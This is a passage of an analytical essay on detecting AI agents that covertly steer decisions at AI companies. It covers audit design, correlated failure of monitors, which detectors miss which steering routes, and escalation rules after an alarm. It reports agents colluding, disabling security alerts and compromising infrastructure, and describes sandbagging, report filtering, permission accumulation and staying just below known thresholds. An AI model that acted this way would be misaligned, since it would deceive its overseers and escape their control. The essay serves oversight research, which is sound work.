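Most of the proposed remedies come from banking, nuclear inspection and protected medical data. Evaluators can work on company devices in a separate room and submit their notes for screening before they leave. They can also sign confidentiality agreements and wait before taking a job with a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict rules could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival. The agreement can also require evaluators who receive a court order to notify the developer where the law permits and to ask the court for confidential treatment.

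Some of these remedies weaken an audit. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, company staff accompanied both researchers on site. Escorts protect secrets, but employees may speak less freely in front of them. Activity logs can reveal whether an evaluator strays outside the agreed scope, but if agents run the logging system, they can see which records she opened. The company could avoid this by having people rather than agents administer the evaluators' accounts on separate machines.

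Charnock and colleagues also mention an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing that an assessment took place. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that matter most. An audit with such a clause therefore gives outsiders little assurance if its findings are not published.

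### How an audit can miss capture

Even evaluators with extensive access may start from evidence that agents prepared. Suppose they ask for every disputed decision about computing resources from the last quarter. An engineer passes the request to an agent, which writes a database query that leaves out the cases settled by an informal message. The evaluators receive 3,000 accurate records and have no reason to suspect that another 400 are missing. They would do better to run the query themselves on a log store that agents don't control, then compare the total with a separate count from the scheduler.

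In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not access OpenAI's infrastructure data directly, so they had to ask for datasets and learn from staff how OpenAI had built them. OpenAI was forthcoming, and the investigators believe the broader datasets it provided greatly improved their report. But if a company's staff in turn rely on agents to answer such requests, the company could be just as forthcoming and still pass on a biased dataset.

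The evaluators may then need an AI model to read the evidence, as Wijk and colleagues did. OpenAI gradually let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute with GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not fully check the model's work. They found no specific case of it lying, but wrote that they "cannot rule out" that it lied or deliberately gave a misleading picture. They also worried that reading about agents colluding could have prompted the model to collude.

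Like the company's own staff, evaluators can use a second reader from another developer and test readers on transcripts with planted misconduct. But a reader that reports every planted case could still hide real misconduct.

Evaluators who don't use AI to read transcripts can cover only a small sample. Six people reading eight hours a day, at 15 minutes per transcript, would read about 12,500 in a quarter. Anthropic's published figures imply at least 650 million transcripts in that time. If one in a million contained steering, the six readers would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs similarly argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a company of this kind and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

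That objection is much weaker for a consistent tilt. To detect the 55% share in the compute-triage example, evaluators need about 620 real decisions, assuming they know the fair share is 50%. One person could classify these in about four weeks, at 15 minutes each. Six people are too few to search a whole company for a rare act, but enough to test several specific suspicions about its decisions. They should pick the decisions themselves and spend little time on material the company chose to show them.

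The developer also influences the questions. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions about the agents. Its own handling of the incident was out of scope, as were its planned remedies and the agents' later compromise of its infrastructure. The investigators could therefore explain how agents cooperated, but not why people let the tests continue after an alert, which would have said more about the company's control over its apparatus. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. (The evaluators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.)

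### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Wijk and colleagues also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no fee, so the pressure came from the need for future access, which a developer can grant or refuse.

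The best evidence on how such pressure affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which were randomly placed under new rules. Under these rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

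Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, compared with 59% according to the repeat measurements. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers changed several rules together, the experiment doesn't clearly separate the effects of assignment, payment and repeat measurements.

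The Gujarat result is a warning for AI audits because the incentives are similar enough. Developers choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. No study has measured whether this makes AI evaluators less truthful, and the Gujarat figures can't show how large the effect would be. The cases also differ, since METR publishes its methods and limitations and has a public reputation that a small local auditor may lack.

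The remedies would be harder to copy. No instrument measures steering, so an audit can't be checked the way a technician rechecks a chimney, by measuring the same pollutant against the same limit. The closest equivalent would be for a second team to repeat part of the audit from the original records without seeing the first team's conclusions. Random assignment would also be difficult, because it needs a large pool of auditors and only a handful of organizations can do this work. A central fund would be easier to set up. All developers could pay into it, and an independent body could choose the evaluators and decide whether to rehire them.

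Better incentives would also address only part of the problem. Many auditors in Gujarat could have measured the pollution correctly but reported false figures. An honest auditor looking for capture might still miss it because the records she received were incomplete or the model that read them left something out.

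## How the detectors fail together, and what happens after an alarm

Incomplete records that mislead an auditor can also mislead the staff who compare logs or look for anomalies. The five detectors together therefore provide less protection than five independent ones would.

### One shared fault

Suppose each detector misses 30% of captures, and their misses are unrelated. All five then miss a capture with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Now add a 10% chance that one fault has disabled all of them, which makes this a common-cause failure. The probability becomes

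0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.102

That is 10.2%, about 42 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. A sixth detector with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 10.1%, while halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it to 5.2%.

The difference matters to a board that has heard no alarm. If its members initially estimate a 10% chance that agents have captured the company, silence from five independent detectors that never give false alarms should lower that estimate to about 0.03%. With the shared fault, it should fall only to 1.1%.

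Detectors can also fail together even when none of them is faulty, because some captures are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all captures are easy, and each detector misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard, and each detector misses 50%. Each detector still misses 30% of captures on average. But about 1.6% of captures now get past all five detectors, more than six times the original figure, and almost all of those are hard ones.

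### Faults that capture makes more likely

In ordinary engineering, a shared fault is usually an accident, such as a power cut that stops both a pump and its backup. At an AI company, steering agents or routine delegation could also cause a shared fault.

If agents write the monitoring code, one change to a shared library could affect the logs, the delivery of honeypots and the anomaly scores at once. If one model family does the work being monitored, grades the honeypots, sorts the flagged transcripts and reads the evidence for the auditors, it will have the same blind spots in all four jobs.

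Relying on a single log is just as risky. Staff may use it to choose which tasks people repeat, to calculate baselines and to answer auditors' requests. If the log leaves out decisions that agents settle by message, those decisions will be missing from every sample drawn from it. If one manager receives every alarm, all five detectors can work perfectly and still achieve nothing, because a manager who has accepted an agent's explanation for one alarm will probably accept a similar one for the next.

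If each of these four faults had only a 2.6% chance of disabling everything, and they arose independently, the total would already be 10%.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that safeguards that start out separate may not stay separate. For example, the honeypot team might adopt the anomaly team's log reader because it is faster. To catch this, staff could list who wrote each detector's code, which model it uses, where its data comes from and who receives its alarms. They could also withhold one kind of log entry for a day, as a drill, and see which teams notice.

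### Separately written programs that failed together

An obvious remedy is to have separate teams build the detectors. Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a computer takes the majority answer. How much this improves reliability depends on how independently the programs fail.

Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption, and published a longer journal paper in 1986. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran one million tests on them. Individually, the programs were extremely reliable. But the number of tests on which more than one failed was substantially higher than independence would predict. (If two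 programs each fail on one test in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, they should fail together on only one in a million.)

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion was the fairly modest one that engineers should use the method with care and allow for dependent errors when they estimate its reliability.

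The experiment is most relevant to detectors that do the same job, such as two monitors that separate teams build from the same list of known misconduct. Both teams may overlook whatever the list leaves out. The result applies less to a honeypot and a cloud bill, which have much less in common.

Testing can't easily prove that detectors are independent either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom. An AI company would aim for a less demanding rate, but to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.24% of captures get past all five detectors, it would still have to stage about 1,230 captures and detect every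 one. Detecting all of 28 staged captures would only rule out a miss rate above about 10%.

### Which detector covers which route

Even fully independent detectors give little protection against a route of steering that most of them can't detect. In this table, a strong detector misses 30% of cases, a weak one misses 80% and a blind one misses all. Nobody has measured these rates, so the ratings are rough judgments from the evidence on each detector. The last column assumes the detectors share no fault.

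| Route | Honeypot tasks | Human-only projects | Independent logs | Anomaly detection | Outside audits | All five miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing options | Weak | Strong | Blind | Weak | Weak | 15% |
| Filtering or framing reports | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | 5% |
| Doing some work worse | Weak | Strong | Blind | Weak | Weak | 15% |
| Accumulating permissions and resources | Strong | Blind | Strong | Strong | Strong | 0.8% |
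| Shaping successor models | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | 33% |

The detectors cover permissions better than any other route, because every grant can leave a record. Human-only projects don't cover this route, because repeating an agent's analysis doesn't show what its account can access.

Honeypots work well for reports because staff can plant a bad result and see whether the agent mentions it. They are weaker for options, because a shortlist of three experiments out of nine seldom has a provably wrong answer. Logs are blind to an option that the agent never wrote down. They are also blind to effort, since a log can show that an agent spent an hour debugging but not whether it tried. (The compute-triage example is easier than the first row suggests, because the scheduler records both projects and staff can count which one wins.)

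Projects staffed only by humans are the only strong detector of agents that hide options or do some work worse. If executives close these projects to save money, the chance that every detector misses either kind of steering rises from 15% to 51%.

No detector is strong against agents that shape their successors. A honeypot can test whether an agent tampers with one set of training data, but many small changes could each pass such a test. People can't train a comparable model by hand. A log can show who changed the training data, but not how that affected the new model. A trait that all previous models had will look normal. Auditors who can examine training data and intermediate versions, as Apollo is due to do at OpenAI, may turn out to deserve a better rating.

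The 10% shared fault would raise the figure for permissions from 0.8% to 10.7%, so a company that wants better coverage there should look for shared faults before adding another detector. For successor models, the same fault would raise the figure only from 33% to 39%, so the main problem there is the lack of a good detector.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the cumulative-sum test at the fictional company raises an alarm in week 10. The alarm should reach two people in different reporting lines at the same time, such as the head of security and someone who works directly for the board. The agents should have no way to mute or edit the message. Whatever its reason, OpenAI's agent showed in October that an agent can switch off security alerts.

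Two or three people then check the alarm without using the company's agents. They need simple programs written by people and their own access to the log store. To check the agents' classification of the 1,000 contested cases, they would have to reclassify the cases by hand, which would take three people about ten working days at 15 minutes a case. They would also look for innocent causes, such as better requests from the capability teams. Even if the count is right, part of the tilt in those ten weeks may be chance, because an alarm is more likely when chance adds to the tilt. To confirm the tilt, the checkers need new cases or pairs of requests that differ only in the class of project.

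The company can't carry on as usual for those ten days, because a decision to pause a training run is useless if it comes after the run has finished.

Some temporary steps cause little disruption and are easy to undo. Staff can stop deleting old logs, refuse new permissions for agents and decide contested cases themselves. Pausing a training run is far more disruptive, and switching off most of the agents would also stop the safety research they do.

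The choice depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose the leaders put the chance of capture at 1% beforehand, and the detector catches 70% of captures and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no capture. After the alarm, the chance is about 12%. If an independent detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 66%. If the two detectors always give the same result, the chance stays at 12%.

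A step is worth taking if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that the step would avert if it is, and C is the cost of the step. Having people decide 100 contested cases for a week, at two hours each and $150 an hour, costs $30,000. At 12%, that is worthwhile if it would avert a loss of about $240,000. A pause in training that costs $30 million would have to avert about $240 million, or about $45 million after the second independent alarm.

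Nobody can estimate L well for apparatus capture, and a leader who dislikes the result can always choose a different L. A pause also prevents little harm if nobody investigates during it.

The company should investigate after one alarm and require two only before its most expensive steps. Requiring two would reduce false alarms. If each of five independent detectors gives a false alarm in 5% of months, at least one will do so in 23% of months, but two or more will do so in only 2.3%. However, requiring two would also miss more real cases, because most detectors work poorly or not at all against some routes. With the rates in the coverage table, at least one detector would catch agents that do some work worse in 85% of cases, but two or more would do so in only 37%.

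### Why leaders may explain an alarm away

An executive who hears of the triage alarm will ask the computing team what happened. The team will ask the agents that run the queue, and within minutes the agents may produce a detailed, accurate account of why each capability project won. The people who check by hand won't have an answer for two weeks. If the executive also asks what a pause would cost, agents will probably prepare that estimate too.

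This can go wrong even if the agents aren't lying, because their justifications can all be true and still not explain the combined effect of their decisions. The harm from a pause is also much easier to see than the harm from steering. A pause delays a model with a known launch date and budget, but nobody can identify the safety experiment that was never run and might have found something. After several false alarms, even a careful executive will tend to expect the next alarm to be false too.

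Leaders do make large sacrifices when a fault is obvious. OpenAI canceled the release of a new Astra model because it judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Slow steering would rarely produce such clear evidence.

The leaders can reduce the problem by agreeing on their response before there is an alarm to argue about. The fictional company might adopt rules like these:

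| Signal | Automatic step | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm | Log deletion stops and people begin checking the alarm | The people checking it, jointly |
| They find no innocent cause within three days | People decide the affected cases, and agents get no new permissions | The chief executive, with written reasons to the board |
| A detector with separate data also raises an alarm, or the checkers can't get the records they need | New training runs pause | The board |

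Under the rules, executives have to justify restarting something profitable, so the people who suspect steering don't have to persuade busy executives to stop it. The condition about missing records matters because the agents might otherwise benefit from a gap in the log.

A fixed threshold can fail in two ways. Agents that learn the exact number could stay just below it, so the company should keep the numbers out of documents that agents can search. And if a threshold triggers a burdensome step every month, the executives will raise it or start granting exceptions.

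Direct access to the board lets the people who checked the alarm present the original records in person, without first clearing their findings with the executives or an agent that writes briefings. The board members may know little about computing queues, and they will hear from the executives too, but they can ask why the two accounts differ. Charnock and colleagues suggest that serious findings from outside evaluators go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt. The company could treat alarms from its own staff the same way.

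A reorganization can also eliminate the team meant to receive an alarm. In August 2026, OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts this as the third safety structure the company has taken apart. OpenAI may have moved the work elsewhere, and a reorganization is not evidence of steering. Still, the rules should name a substitute for every recipient.

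### Employees as a source of alarms

Employees can notice things that logs don't record, and evidence from fraud suggests that companies should take their reports seriously. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against the organizations they worked for. Tips revealed 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they helped reveal roughly a quarter of all the cases. External audits revealed only about 2% of the cases, although 83% of the victim organizations had them.

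Audits of accounts may be more useful than these figures suggest, because they have other purposes and may deter fraud that would otherwise have appeared in the survey. The survey also covers only frauds that somebody discovered and that examiners chose to report. If tips are good at finding one kind of fraud and nothing finds another, the survey will overstate how well tips work.

AI steering would probably produce fewer tips than fraud does. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioral warning sign, and agents have no private lives in which coworkers could notice such signs. In the compute-triage example, no team sees enough cases to suspect anything. Employees would be more useful where they handle the evidence themselves, like the engineer who approves permissions 50 at a time.

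Employees' tips are useful mainly because they may not share the other detectors' faults. Suppose employees would miss 80% of captures but don't depend on the logs, code or models that the other detectors use. Adding their tips would lower the earlier 10.2% chance of missing a capture to 8.2%. A sixth detector with the shared fault would lower it much less, even if it were far more sensitive than the employees. Tips would help less if employees learned most of what they know from agents' reports.

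Tips can still stop at one manager. In the ACFE survey, 32% of whistleblowers who reported outside a formal channel went first to their direct supervisor, the most common choice. Frauds typically lasted 11 months at organizations with a formal reporting mechanism and 17 months at those without one. Organizations with such mechanisms may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

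### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Korbak, who had been METR's contact at the company. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

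OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a memo OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not fire employees for raising concerns.

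The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's report, Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed that access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they coordinated their communication with outsiders with board members and senior executives. METR declined to comment on the firings.

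OpenAI has not publicly given details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages make a suspected leak harder to rule out. But the firings could discourage tips even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less to outside evaluators. The three researchers warn in their letter that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include a culture of open dialogue with outside researchers.

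Apparatus capture would make this conflict harder to avoid. An employee who suspects that agents read the company's internal messages has a good reason to use her own phone and an outside app, which may look just like a leak to a security team. The company could approve a safer route in advance by naming a contact at an outside evaluator and another on the board, listing the secrets employees must still withhold, and requiring the board to review any plan to fire someone who has used the route. The outside contact could then compare reports from several employees, each of whom may have noticed only one missing proposal.
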